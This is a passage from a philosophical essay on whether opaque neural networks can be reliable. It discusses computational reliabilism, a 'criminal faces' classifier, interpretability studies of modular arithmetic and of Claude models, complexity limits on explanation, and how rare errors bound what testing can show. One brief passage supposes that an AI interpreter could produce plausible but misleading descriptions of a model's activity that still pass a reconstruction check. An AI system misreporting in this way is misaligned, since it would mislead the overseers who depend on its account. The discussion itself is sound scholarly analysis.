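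The social construction of reliability covers debate, replication and other ways communities come to accept or reject algorithms and their outputs. After Richardson's team announced its result, Ennio Favalli and colleagues warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, which would endanger patients with poor immunity. Richardson largely accepted the warning, and according to Durán further laboratory tests supported his belief in the drug. But these tests and debates were mostly about the drug. If a clinical trial shows that a drug works, doctors are justified in believing that it does, even if the program that suggested it is unreliable. One good suggestion is also only weak evidence about the program's other suggestions.

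*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes this type of indicator as concerning "socially mediated processes of acceptance". Acceptance is evidence of reliability only if the community tends to reject bad methods, which would need separate evidence.

### From frequency to propensity

Durán also says that reliability is more than a track record. He prefers to define it as a propensity to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't occurred. He contrasts this with Goldman's "frequentist" view, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Goldman's notion of reliability can be understood in either sense, and the 2018 paper also allowed both.

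Durán considers the distinction unproblematic for his purposes and doesn't pursue it, but it matters considerably for trained networks. Suppose the X-ray network has been right about 900 of 1,000 patients at the hospital where staff mark the scans of seriously ill patients. Its record is 90 per cent, but if it relies on the marker, its propensity to be right elsewhere may be no better than chance. A well-made network that nobody has used yet has no record, but it may have a high propensity to be right.

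A propensity is harder to know than a record, and someone has to say which cases are in the appropriate range. Durán recognises part of this problem when he says that algorithms may be reliable only locally. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations in South Korea and Denmark often failed to match those of local doctors. He also writes that an algorithm's propensity shifts if failures continue over time. For a program that stays the same, used on the same kinds of cases, it would be more accurate to say that the failures reveal what its propensity was all along. (Critics of reliabilism raise the further worry that a process with an excellent propensity may still make rare but disastrous errors.)

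### A classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán's main test case is a network that, he argues, is accurate and yet gives nobody a justified belief. Wu and Zhang, in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, tried to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They collected 1,856 ID photos of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 and cropped them to the face. They took 1,126 photos of men they classed as non-criminals from the Internet. The other 730 came from the police, and 330 of these showed wanted suspects. (Wu and Zhang say that 235 of the 730 had committed violent crimes and "the remaining 536" non-violent ones, which makes 771.)

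They split the photos into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. Their best classifier, a convolutional network, labelled 89.51 per cent of the photos correctly. Calling every man a non-criminal would have been correct for 60.7 per cent of the photos.

Durán reports a different figure, 0.9540, which is the area under a curve, but takes it to mean that the network was right about 95 per cent of the time. The curve plots the share of the criminal set that the network flags against the share of the non-criminal set that it flags, as the cut-off score varies. The area equals the chance that a random photo from the criminal set scores higher than a random photo from the non-criminal set, which can be very different from the share of correct answers. Suppose two photos from the criminal set score 0.4 and 0.3, and two from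 the non-criminal set score 0.2 and 0.1. Both photos from the criminal set score higher than both of the others, so the area is 1, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the network calls all four men non-criminals and is right about only two. For Wu and Zhang's photos, 95.4 per cent accuracy would mean about 85 mistakes, whereas 89.51 per cent means about 195.

Wu and Zhang tried to rule out overfitting, in which a classifier memorises its training examples instead of learning a general pattern, by assigning the labels at random and repeating the experiments. Accuracy fell to 48 per cent, and they concluded that the earlier success must reflect a real difference between the two sets of photos. The check adds little support for this conclusion, because a classifier that had merely memorised its training photos would also be right about half the time on new photos with random labels. The network's accuracy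 in the original tests is better evidence against simple memorising, because those tests used photos it hadn't seen in training.

Even if the two sets of photos really differ, the difference need not be between criminals and other people. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, point out that every photo in one set came from the police and every photo in the other from the Internet, so the network could use any consistent difference between the two sources. Randomizing the labels can't expose this problem, because it breaks the connection between label and source as well as any between label and face.

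Wu and Zhang (2017) replied to such objections in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, saying that they had taken steps to remove traces of different cameras. When they added visible noise to the photos, the network still classified 76.88 per cent of them correctly. This result makes camera traces less likely to explain all of the network's success, but noise doesn't remove differences in how relaxed or prosperous the men looked. Wu and Zhang say that organisations such as law firms and estate agents took most of the photos of non-criminals for their websites. They also admit that they couldn't control for social and economic status, and expect the network would have done worse if they had.

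They also calculate what a positive result would mean for an ordinary Chinese man if the network worked as well as it did in their tests. They assume that it flags 89 per cent of criminals and 7 per cent of other men, and that 0.36 per cent of men are criminals. The chance that a man it flags is a criminal is then

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.044,

or about one in 23. In their own collection of photos, where 39 per cent of the men are in the criminal set, the same rates would make about 89 per cent of positive results correct. So Goldman's original theory already explains why someone who believed the network's positive results about men in general would be unjustified, since most of those beliefs would be false. Wu and Zhang themselves strongly oppose any practical use of the classifier.

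Durán gives other reasons. He says that accurate predictions don't make a theory true, as Ptolemy's astronomy showed, and that developers can raise accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings. He also objects that the network has no connection with criminology, psychology or law, although what counts as a crime depends on society. In his view, Wu and Zhang confuse being justified in calling the output technically correct with being justified in believing it.

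It isn't obvious that a reliabilist can say all this. If the network did tend to identify criminals correctly across an appropriate range of men, its outputs would be reliable whether or not it used any criminology. Durán insists that Wu and Zhang lack justification however accurate the network is, which seems to add a requirement beyond reliability. In his preprint, he wrote that reliability doesn't depend exclusively on predictive accuracy. He dropped the word "exclusively" in the published chapter, although he still lists high accuracy as an indicator of reliability.

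The better reply is that accuracy in one test is only one indicator of reliability, and other evidence can outweigh it. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five photos of one man, taken before he thinks of a crime, after he decides to commit it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. Nothing about planning, committing or being convicted of a crime causes a distinctive change in a face, so we have no reason to expect a network to label all five photos correctly. This gives us reason to doubt the network's propensity to label photos correctly, whatever its test result, without looking inside it.

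### Reliable systems in medicine

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply computational reliabilism to medicine. They argue that a doctor can be justified in trusting the results of an opaque system if it is reliable, and that more transparency isn't always necessary. They add that this justification is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result. The X-ray network may give a doctor good reason to believe that her patient has a tumour, but she still has to consider whether he is strong enough for surgery and whether he wants it.

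A doctor does not need to be justified in believing that a patient has a tumour before ordering a biopsy. A 20 per cent chance of a tumour may be a good reason to order one, although it would be a bad reason to believe that the patient has a tumour. But she does need good grounds for thinking that the chance is about 20 per cent, which tests of the network can provide.

Doctors already use many instruments that they don't fully understand. Durán makes a similar comparison with the microscope. He attributes its reliability to the laws of optics used in its design, the skill of the observer and a scientific community able to judge what observers report. The comparison supports the claim that a user doesn't need to understand an instrument completely. It gives less support to relying on something that nobody understands, since the people who design microscopes understand optics.

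Such understanding helps people decide whether a test result holds in conditions that weren't tested. A hospital can check a liquid thermometer in melting ice (0°C) and boiling water (100°C) and then rely on it at 37°C, because physicists know that the liquid expands fairly steadily in between. Nobody knows in the same way how a different scanner would change the X-ray network's scores, so the hospital would have to test the network again if it bought one.

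## How much of a trained network's opacity better tools can remove

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to understand trained networks as well as physicists understand a thermometer, by working out what computation their weights carry out. Researchers in this field have an advantage over physicists and biologists. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* points out that mathematics and code specify a network completely, so prediction is limited mostly by how intelligible the network is, rather than by a gap between theory and the real object. Researchers can read every weight, change any unit and run the network again. If this access were enough to make every network intelligible, the opacity of networks would depend on our tools.

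### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported an early success in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, where the count goes back to 0 when it reaches 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but had only one layer. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all the other pairs right too.

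To find out how, they used Fourier transforms, which split a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The weights that first encode each number used only six of 56 possible frequencies to any real extent, and the later parts of the network used five of those. This suggested that the network was adding numbers by adding angles. An ordinary clock can illustrate the method, with 9 + 5 as the sum:

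1. Turn each number into an angle. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes A = 270° and 5 becomes B = 150°. Store the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (0, −1) for A and (−0.87, 0.5) for B.
2. Combine them with two identities from school trigonometry: cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The results are 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock.
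3. Give each possible answer, with angle C, the score cos(A + B − C). The right answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

The network does this with 113 positions and five frequencies at once. At frequency k, the number n has the angle 2πkn/113, so the clock hand goes round k times as n runs from 0 to 112. The network adds up the scores from frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency alone would separate the answers poorly. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. If all five frequencies count equally, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total and the right one scores 5.

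Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. For 433 of the 512 middle units, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variation in the unit's activity. The scores predicted by the account explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. The researchers also altered the network and measured its loss, which would be about 4.73 if it gave all 113 answers the same probability.

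| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the sines and cosines of the five frequencies in the middle units' activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those sines and cosines and keep everything else | 5.27 |

The last row is the most convincing, because without the five frequencies the network does worse than guessing. But the account gives a lower loss than the network itself, and a perfect description would give the same loss, so the network must also be doing something that the account leaves out and that slightly harms its answers.

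The same work helped explain why the network showed grokking, the late jump in performance on new examples. Nanda and colleagues found that the network memorised its examples during the first 1,400 passes through the data. It then built up the circular method until about pass 9,400, while its answers to new pairs stayed poor. Weight decay, a part of training that pushes weights towards zero, then removed the memorised answers, and performance jumped. The researchers still couldn't predict when such a jump would happen.

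Multiplication modulo a prime looked much harder to interpret, because the Fourier transform showed a mixture of all the frequencies. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), researchers had been using the wrong transform. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. If we label each number by its exponent, multiplication becomes addition. When the paper analysed the network with a transform suited to this ordering, only a few frequencies stood out.

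This is a very clear case of tool-dependent opacity, because the weights stayed the same and only the method of reading them changed. It is also a favourable case, because people already knew the right answers and mathematicians had worked out the necessary theory long before. The analysis of addition took a lot of manual effort, although *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reused it for a network that produces images. One analysis also does not settle how every network adds. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that different training settings can lead to quite different mechanisms for the same task.

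### Tracing one answer through a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of its units respond to many unrelated things, so they are hard to label. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used attribution graphs, which a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes in detail.

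They trained a substitute for part of the model. It imitates the original units with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a single recognisable concept. People label a feature by looking at texts that activate it. The researchers then ran the substitute on one prompt and calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the output. They deleted the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand, which left a diagram small enough to read.

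In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The diagram also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. Because the diagram describes the substitute, the researchers checked it against the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the original model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

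Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this is their impression and not a measured rate. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For example, wherever the substitute differs from the original, the graph contains an "error node" that nobody can interpret. The substitute also copies the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, so the graph doesn't show why a piece of information went where it did.

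These successes show that part of a large model's opacity came from the limits of earlier tools. The other three-quarters of the prompts are harder to classify, because a reading may fail due to the tool. Lindsey and colleagues found, for instance, that the model chose a rhyme word before writing the line in about half of the poems they studied. They couldn't tell whether it wrote the others without planning or their features had missed the planned word. Two months later, Anthropic released the method for use on other models and said in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs only partly reveal a model's steps.

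### Words inside a language model

Gurnee and colleagues went further in July 2026 with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for internal states that make a model likely to output a certain word, now or later. At each layer, a model holds a long list of numbers, h, for every position in the text. The researchers calculated how a small change in h would change the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gave them one table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read a layer, they compute

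lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where W is the model's ordinary last step from numbers to words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the results into shares that add up to 1. The words with the largest shares form the reading. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens, and use "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that a few such words can account for.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider component with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 prompts that required a similar unspoken step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

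Another experiment shows why the swaps are necessary. The researchers gave the model short passages in Spanish and other languages, and the lens showed the name of the language whatever they asked the model to do. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish. So a word can be readable inside a model without affecting the task, and someone who only read the lens would have explained the continuation wrongly.

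The J-space never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, but it affects the model's answers more than that figure suggests. In a further test on 90 prompts, the researchers split their representation of the unspoken concept into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases, although it carried only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent of cases, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped that change from affecting the J-space. Still, Anthropic says in its summary that the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does, such as writing grammatical sentences or recalling simple facts.

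Gurnee and colleagues report other gaps. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, and it lists words without showing how they are related. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and some readings in later layers make no sense. The researchers can't predict which tasks will use the J-space and don't know how concepts get into it.

These results can't refute Humphreys's suggestion that networks may represent things people can't interpret. The lens finds representations that already correspond to words, so it would miss even an important pattern if people had no word for it. The representations it does find were opaque only because people lacked a tool to read them. It remains unknown whether a better tool or new concepts would let people interpret the rest, or whether it will always be beyond them.

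### The cost of asking for explanations

Some computer scientists have tried to prove that networks are hard to explain. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) compares types of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about why a model classified an input as it did. Types that require less computation count as more interpretable.

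For two kinds of model, even large ones, we can quickly find the fewest inputs that would have to change to give a different answer. Suppose a bank gives points for each yes-or-no item on a form and grants a loan if the total is high enough. To find the fewest changes that would get an applicant the loan, we rank the items by how many points each change would add and work down from the top until the total is high enough. With a decision tree, we look at each end point that gives the other answer, count how many of the applicant's inputs would have to differ to reach it, and take the smallest count.

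Finding inputs that change a network's output can require solving a logical puzzle. In the exclusive-or network, the unit h2 computes "and". A unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) gives "not". We can combine such units into a network that outputs 1 exactly when a long logical formula is true. If the network currently outputs 0, finding inputs that change the output to 1 means finding values that make the formula true.

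P is the class of problems that some method always solves in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions we can check that quickly. The formula puzzle is in NP, since we can put the values in and see whether the formula comes out true. It is also as hard as anything in NP, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other NP problem. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but this is unproved. Barceló and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, linear models, like the bank's points, and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks. They find no clear order between linear models and trees. A finer analysis suggests that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones.

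As *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) describes the idea, a model counts as uninterpretable if computing an explanation is intractable, which roughly means that the time needed grows too fast for large cases to be feasible. This measures how hard an explanation is for a computer to find, which can be very different from how hard the model is for a person to understand. If the bank's form had a million items, a computer would still find the smallest change quickly, but no applicant could understand how the bank reached its decision.

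The theorems also concern the worst case. They say that no fast method works for every network, and this leaves open whether the question is hard for any particular one. Someone can build a network around a logical puzzle on purpose, but it takes separate evidence to show that training on chest X-rays produces anything similar. Nor do the theorems say how long the work would take for a network of a given size. And a doctor rarely needs the smallest possible change, so an approximate answer may be good enough for her. (Approximate answers can be hard to compute too, but that needs its own proof.)

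A circuit is a part of a network that produces some behaviour by itself. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied the complexity of circuit discovery in a 2025 paper. The Higgs classifier has 360,000 connections between its hidden layers, and if a circuit may include or omit each of them, the number of possible circuits has more than 108,000 digits. A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard, since navigation software quickly finds the shortest of a vast number of routes. But *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) cites Adolfi and his co-authors for the claim that going through all the circuits of a complex model is intractable. In practice, researchers estimate the importance of each component separately, which is much faster but doesn't guarantee that they find the right circuit.

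Méloux and colleagues think that these hardness results suggest "fundamental limits" on interpretability. Laplace's demon could answer each question by a finite search, so the limits aren't fundamental in Boge and Grünke's sense. But they apply to computers as well as people, like the limit Symons and Horner draw from counting the paths through a program. The results make it unlikely that any tool could answer such questions for all networks. To that extent they support essential opacity, but they give no reason to think that a particular network is essentially opaque.

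### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues also asked whether there is only one explanation to find. They trained a network with two middle layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or, because a network that small could be searched almost exhaustively. They then tried two strategies that interpretability researchers use on larger models.

In one, they removed every possible combination of units and connections and kept the 85 resulting circuits that still gave all the right answers. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", so that every gate's value fitted both the unit's activity and the gates before it. They found 45,543 readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

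In the other, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that might carry out the steps. There are many ways to compute exclusive-or, such as checking that at least one input is on but not both, or checking for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". A place counted as a match only if changing the activity there always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. Méloux and colleagues found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

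When the researchers increased the size of each middle layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit-based readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, but only up to four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone.

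Some of these explanations may not compete. If a plane can fly on either of its two engines but is using both, an explanation of how it is flying should mention both. Similarly, a circuit that works when researchers remove everything else may not be the only one the whole network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. Nanda and colleagues did something similar when they showed that the network fails without its five frequencies. Stricter tests would probably eliminate many of the 45,702 explanations, but it is less clear that they would leave only one. Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't single one out either.

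### What there is to know

The nine-parameter network for exclusive-or has the same ambiguity. We described its unit h1 as counting how many inputs are on. We could also say that h1 is above zero when at least one input is on, and that the network therefore computes "at least one, but not both". Both descriptions fit all four input combinations. Someone who has gone through the table already knows every weight and every value, so no further fact about those four cases could tell her which description is right.

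The demon, too, could list every explanation that passes the tests of Méloux and colleagues and still have no basis for choosing one. If only one were the true mechanism, the opacity would be fundamental. It seems more plausible that several are correct summaries of the same arithmetic, and that nothing is left to find out. Méloux and colleagues compare the explanations to two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

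A person might count as knowing all the epistemically relevant elements if she has a description that correctly predicts, in the cases that matter for her purpose, what the network would do with other inputs and after changes to its units. This standard fits Boge and Grünke's account of which information is relevant, and more than one description could meet it. It might be better than requiring her to know the one true algorithm, which can't always be the standard, or just the weights, which the Higgs classifier example showed to be insufficient.

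Ambiguity is harmful when two descriptions of a network agree on the tested cases but disagree on others. "It detects tumours" and "it detects the hospital's marker" could be two such descriptions of the X-ray network. This kind of ignorance is tool-dependent, because researchers can remove the marker from some scans and see whether the scores change.

### When AI systems do the interpreting

The substitute model of Lindsey and colleagues had 30 million features. Labelling them at one minute each would take a person 250 years of full-time work. Nanda and colleagues had already said that researchers would probably need to automate their kind of analysis for larger models, and other AI systems are a natural choice for the work. According to Gurnee and colleagues, researchers already have several methods for describing a model's activity in ordinary sentences. They can have the model describe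 its own activity, train another model to answer questions about it, or train a system to turn the activity into text and then reconstruct the activity from that text. These methods can express relationships that a list of single words can't, but they need far more resources and may produce plausible descriptions with no basis in the activity.

The reconstruction test only partly protects against this. If the system can recover the activity from the text, the text must encode the information somehow, but its ordinary meaning need not match what it encodes. In an extreme case, the system might write "calm sea" whenever the activity concerned tumours. It could then reconstruct the activity accurately from text that would mislead a doctor.

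Nobody can survey the interpreter's computation either, but that doesn't matter if people can check what it produces. A mathematician who receives a short proof from an unknown source can check it line by line without knowing how the author found it. If an AI system had proposed the sine-and-cosine account of modular addition, Nanda and colleagues could have run the same tests on it. The opacity would still have gone, because they would have understood the account and had their own evidence for it.

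With millions of labels, people could check only a sample. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 labels chosen at random and finds that 90 per cent are right. She can infer that between about 88 and 92 per cent of all the labels are right. That may be a good reason to use them, though whether it justifies relying on the model is a separate question. But the labels are useful to her mainly because the interpreter tends to get them right, which is the kind of reason reliabilists offer for believing the original network's outputs. For the labels she hasn't read, her ignorance has only moved from the network to the interpreter's account of it, since she knows that most of them are right but not which ones or what they contain.

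## Whether a good record is enough

Researchers who check 1,000 of an interpreter's labels and then use millions that they haven't read are relying on its record. A hospital does the same when it adopts the X-ray network because it did well in a test. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, but people can't observe reliability directly and have to infer it from a limited number of results. So a critic can deny that reliability is enough to justify a belief, or accept that it is but deny that a good record shows reliability.

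### A single terrible mistake

Humphreys thought that reliabilists count errors without considering how serious they are. In a 2020 talk that Durán quotes, he described a reliable process as one with a high proportion of accurate outputs, but argued that we must weigh this success against the severity of the errors. Serious enough mistakes can undermine our belief that someone knows what he is talking about, even if he is usually right. Humphreys called these "statistically insignificant but serious errors". They are too few to change the success rate noticeably, but he held that a single one can be reason to stop regarding a program as reliable. He gave no rule for identifying serious errors, and Durán leaves that to the relevant community of experts.

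Durán illustrates the problem with the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its navigation software failed while converting a 64-bit number for the rocket's horizontal velocity into a signed 16-bit integer, because the number was larger than 32,767, the most such an integer can hold. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4 without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight. According to Durán, the software had worked on the Ariane 4 flights and in all the testing on Ariane 5, so it was reliable if judged only by how often it had worked.

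The example supports Humphreys less than it seems to. Any rocket that reached the same velocity with the same software would have failed in the same way, so the software's success rate on flights like Ariane 5's was close to zero. Its good record came from a different task, so a reliabilist can say that nobody was justified in relying on the software for the new rocket, without giving special weight to the severity of the error.

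Durán's other example, a program that matches suspects' faces for the police, is harder for the reliabilist. The program might make its one mistake on an ordinary photo under ordinary conditions. If it has matched 10,000 faces and been wrong once, the next match is still very probably right, even if the one mistake sent an innocent man to prison. An expert then has little reason to stop believing the matches, but a court has a good reason not to convict on a match alone, because it must consider how bad an error would be as well as how likely. Humphreys's argument therefore seems to apply better to decisions than to beliefs, though some philosophers would include the stakes when assessing reliability itself.

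One exception is that a strange mistake can be evidence about how a program works. Durán mentions a classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. One such mistake barely changes the success rate, but anyone who learns its cause has reason to doubt the program's answer for every picture with snow.

Durán accepts that Humphreys has found a real problem. He replies that serious errors occur when a reliability indicator (a test, method or practice that gives people reason to think a program reliable) is inadequate, incorrect or missing. An inadequate indicator holds only under certain conditions. For example, tests on uncovered faces were weak evidence that a face-recognition program was reliable once people wore masks in the pandemic. Durán thinks users should then suspend their judgement that the program is reliable until the old conditions return or someone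 fixes it. His example of an incorrect indicator is the accuracy of Wu and Zhang's classifier of "criminal" faces. He thinks indicators based on theories of crime should have replaced it. Users have to give up an indicator when a better one becomes available to them and would make them stop believing that the program is reliable.

In one case, a missing indicator led a program called NarxCare to wrongly flag a patient, Kathryn, as misusing prescription drugs. It had counted drugs prescribed for her pets, because the prescriptions were in her name. Durán relies on scientific and public debate to find such gaps, and he wants doctors to check critical results against the patient's medical history.

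How much this reply helps before an error happens depends on what people already know. Border guards can see that travellers are wearing masks, so they can stop relying on the program before it misidentifies anyone. The Ariane engineers could also have acted in time because, according to Durán, the fault would have been found by formal verification, a mathematical check that a program does what its specification requires. But a missing indicator is usually one that nobody has thought of. After any error, people can name a check that would have caught it, as they can say after Kathryn's case that NarxCare lacked a check for pets' prescriptions. Durán grants in a note that ordinary errors may have the same causes, and he admits that his conditions probably don't cover every case. The conditions are good advice about risks that someone has already identified, but a doctor can't use them today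 to find out whether an indicator is missing.

Durán treats random errors separately. If a one-off fault in the computation produces a grave error, he calls this "epistemic bad luck" and thinks people may go on regarding the program as reliable. To check whether an error was a one-off, they run the program at least twice under similar conditions. If the same error returns, it is almost certainly systematic, but an error that doesn't return may be systematic too. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model might give a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 100 times. A second run would give a harmless answer 99 times out of 100, and the error would look like bad luck. If people asked the question a million times, it would happen about 10,000 times.

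### What 3,000 clean tests show

Rare errors are a problem for testing because a program that makes them may still pass every test. Suppose that a program fails with probability p each time, independently of the other times. The chance that it passes n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably plausible, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

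(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This value of p is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate because, if the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5 per cent chance.

With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is one failure in 1,000 uses. If people use the program a million times, the tests can't rule out 1,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests alone don't show that. The last column of the table gives the chance that a program that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass every test.

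| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate | Chance that the program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 5% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | practically 0 |

This also shows why Humphreys could call his errors statistically insignificant. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound only from 1 to about 1.6 failures in 1,000 uses.

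A reliabilist can accept all of this. A doctor who knows that the X-ray network is wrong at most about once in 1,000 scans has excellent reason to believe its next answer. The bound is a problem for someone responsible for a million answers, or for a system in which a single failure would be a disaster. For some programs, engineers can also prove that the output is correct for every possible input, including untested ones. The Ariane software could have had such a proof, because engineers could define a correct conversion exactly. Nobody can define as exactly which arrangements of pixels show a tumour, so engineers cannot prove that the X-ray network's answers are correct.

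The bound depends on two assumptions. The tests have to be independent, so 3,000 scans from 300 patients may provide little more evidence than one scan from each would. The scans in use also have to resemble those in the tests. If a scanner that was absent from the tests takes 2 per cent of the scans in use, and the network fails on a tenth of those, that scanner alone will account for 2,000 failures in a million uses, twice the number the bound allows.

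### When conditions or the model change

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes several ways the conditions in which a model is used can come to differ from those in which it was tested, a problem computer scientists call dataset shift. A hospital may replace its records software, so that a diagnostic program receives the same information in a different format. Wealthier people with different diseases may move into the area. A celebrity may announce that she has a rare condition, leading many more people to ask doctors to check them for it.

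The celebrity case shows that a record can become misleading even if the program treats each patient as before. Suppose a program detects 90 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people. If 10 per cent of the people tested have the condition, about 67 per cent of its positive results are right. If the publicity brings in so many healthy people that only 2 per cent have the condition, about 27 per cent of its positive results are right.

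Developers often respond to such changes by retraining the program on new data, but retraining can also make its record out of date. Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when users can't understand how or why an update changed a system's reasoning or behaviour. In one of his cases, a doctor enters a patient's details and the program gives diagnosis x. After an update, she enters identical details for another patient and it gives diagnosis y. Two hospitals can also get different diagnoses from identical details at the same time, if each has updated its copy on its own patients. Hatherley stresses that a newer version isn't automatically more accurate, since even presenting the same training data in a different order can change the result.

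The doctor cannot tell from the accuracy of the two versions which diagnosis to believe. Suppose that x and y are the only possible diagnoses, and that the old version diagnosed 900 of 1,000 test patients correctly and the new one 920. If the new version's 80 errors are all among the old one's 100, the versions disagree on 20 patients and the new one is right on all of them. If none of the errors overlap, they disagree on 180 patients, and the new version is right on only 100 of those, or 56 per cent.

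Hatherley thinks that users may need to understand how and why the system's reasoning has changed before they can settle such disagreements. Developers can settle much of the matter without that understanding, by running both versions on the same patients and publishing how often each is right when they disagree. A doctor whose patient is unlike anyone in the test would still be uncertain. Developers also need to test the new version together with its users. Hatherley cites Bansal and colleagues (2019), who found that updates can sharply lower the accuracy of people and programs working together, because users have learned when to rely on the old version. Accuracy recovers once users learn when to rely on the new one, so the team's record also has to start again after an update.

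A similar question arises for reliabilism in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Frise that processes such as weather forecasting become more reliable over time, so reliabilists have to say which times count. For a program that changes in discrete steps, it seems natural to count only the current version's results. But a hospital that installs an update every month would then need 3,000 new tests a month to keep its upper bound on the failure rate at one in 1,000 uses, and a system that learns continuously may never stay the same for long enough to be tested this way. The hospital could instead assess the process of updating. If 60 updates in a row have done no harm, and conditions stay similar, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 5 per cent on the chance that the next one will do harm.

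### Which process has the record

Hatherley also points out that a comparison between a doctor and a program may have different results for the whole population, the local community and patients with a particular disease. There may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the others. This is a case of the generality problem. A belief results from a particular sequence of events, which happens only once. Baker-Hytch (2018) explains in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that a single sequence can't have a success rate. Only a type of process can, and every sequence belongs to many types.

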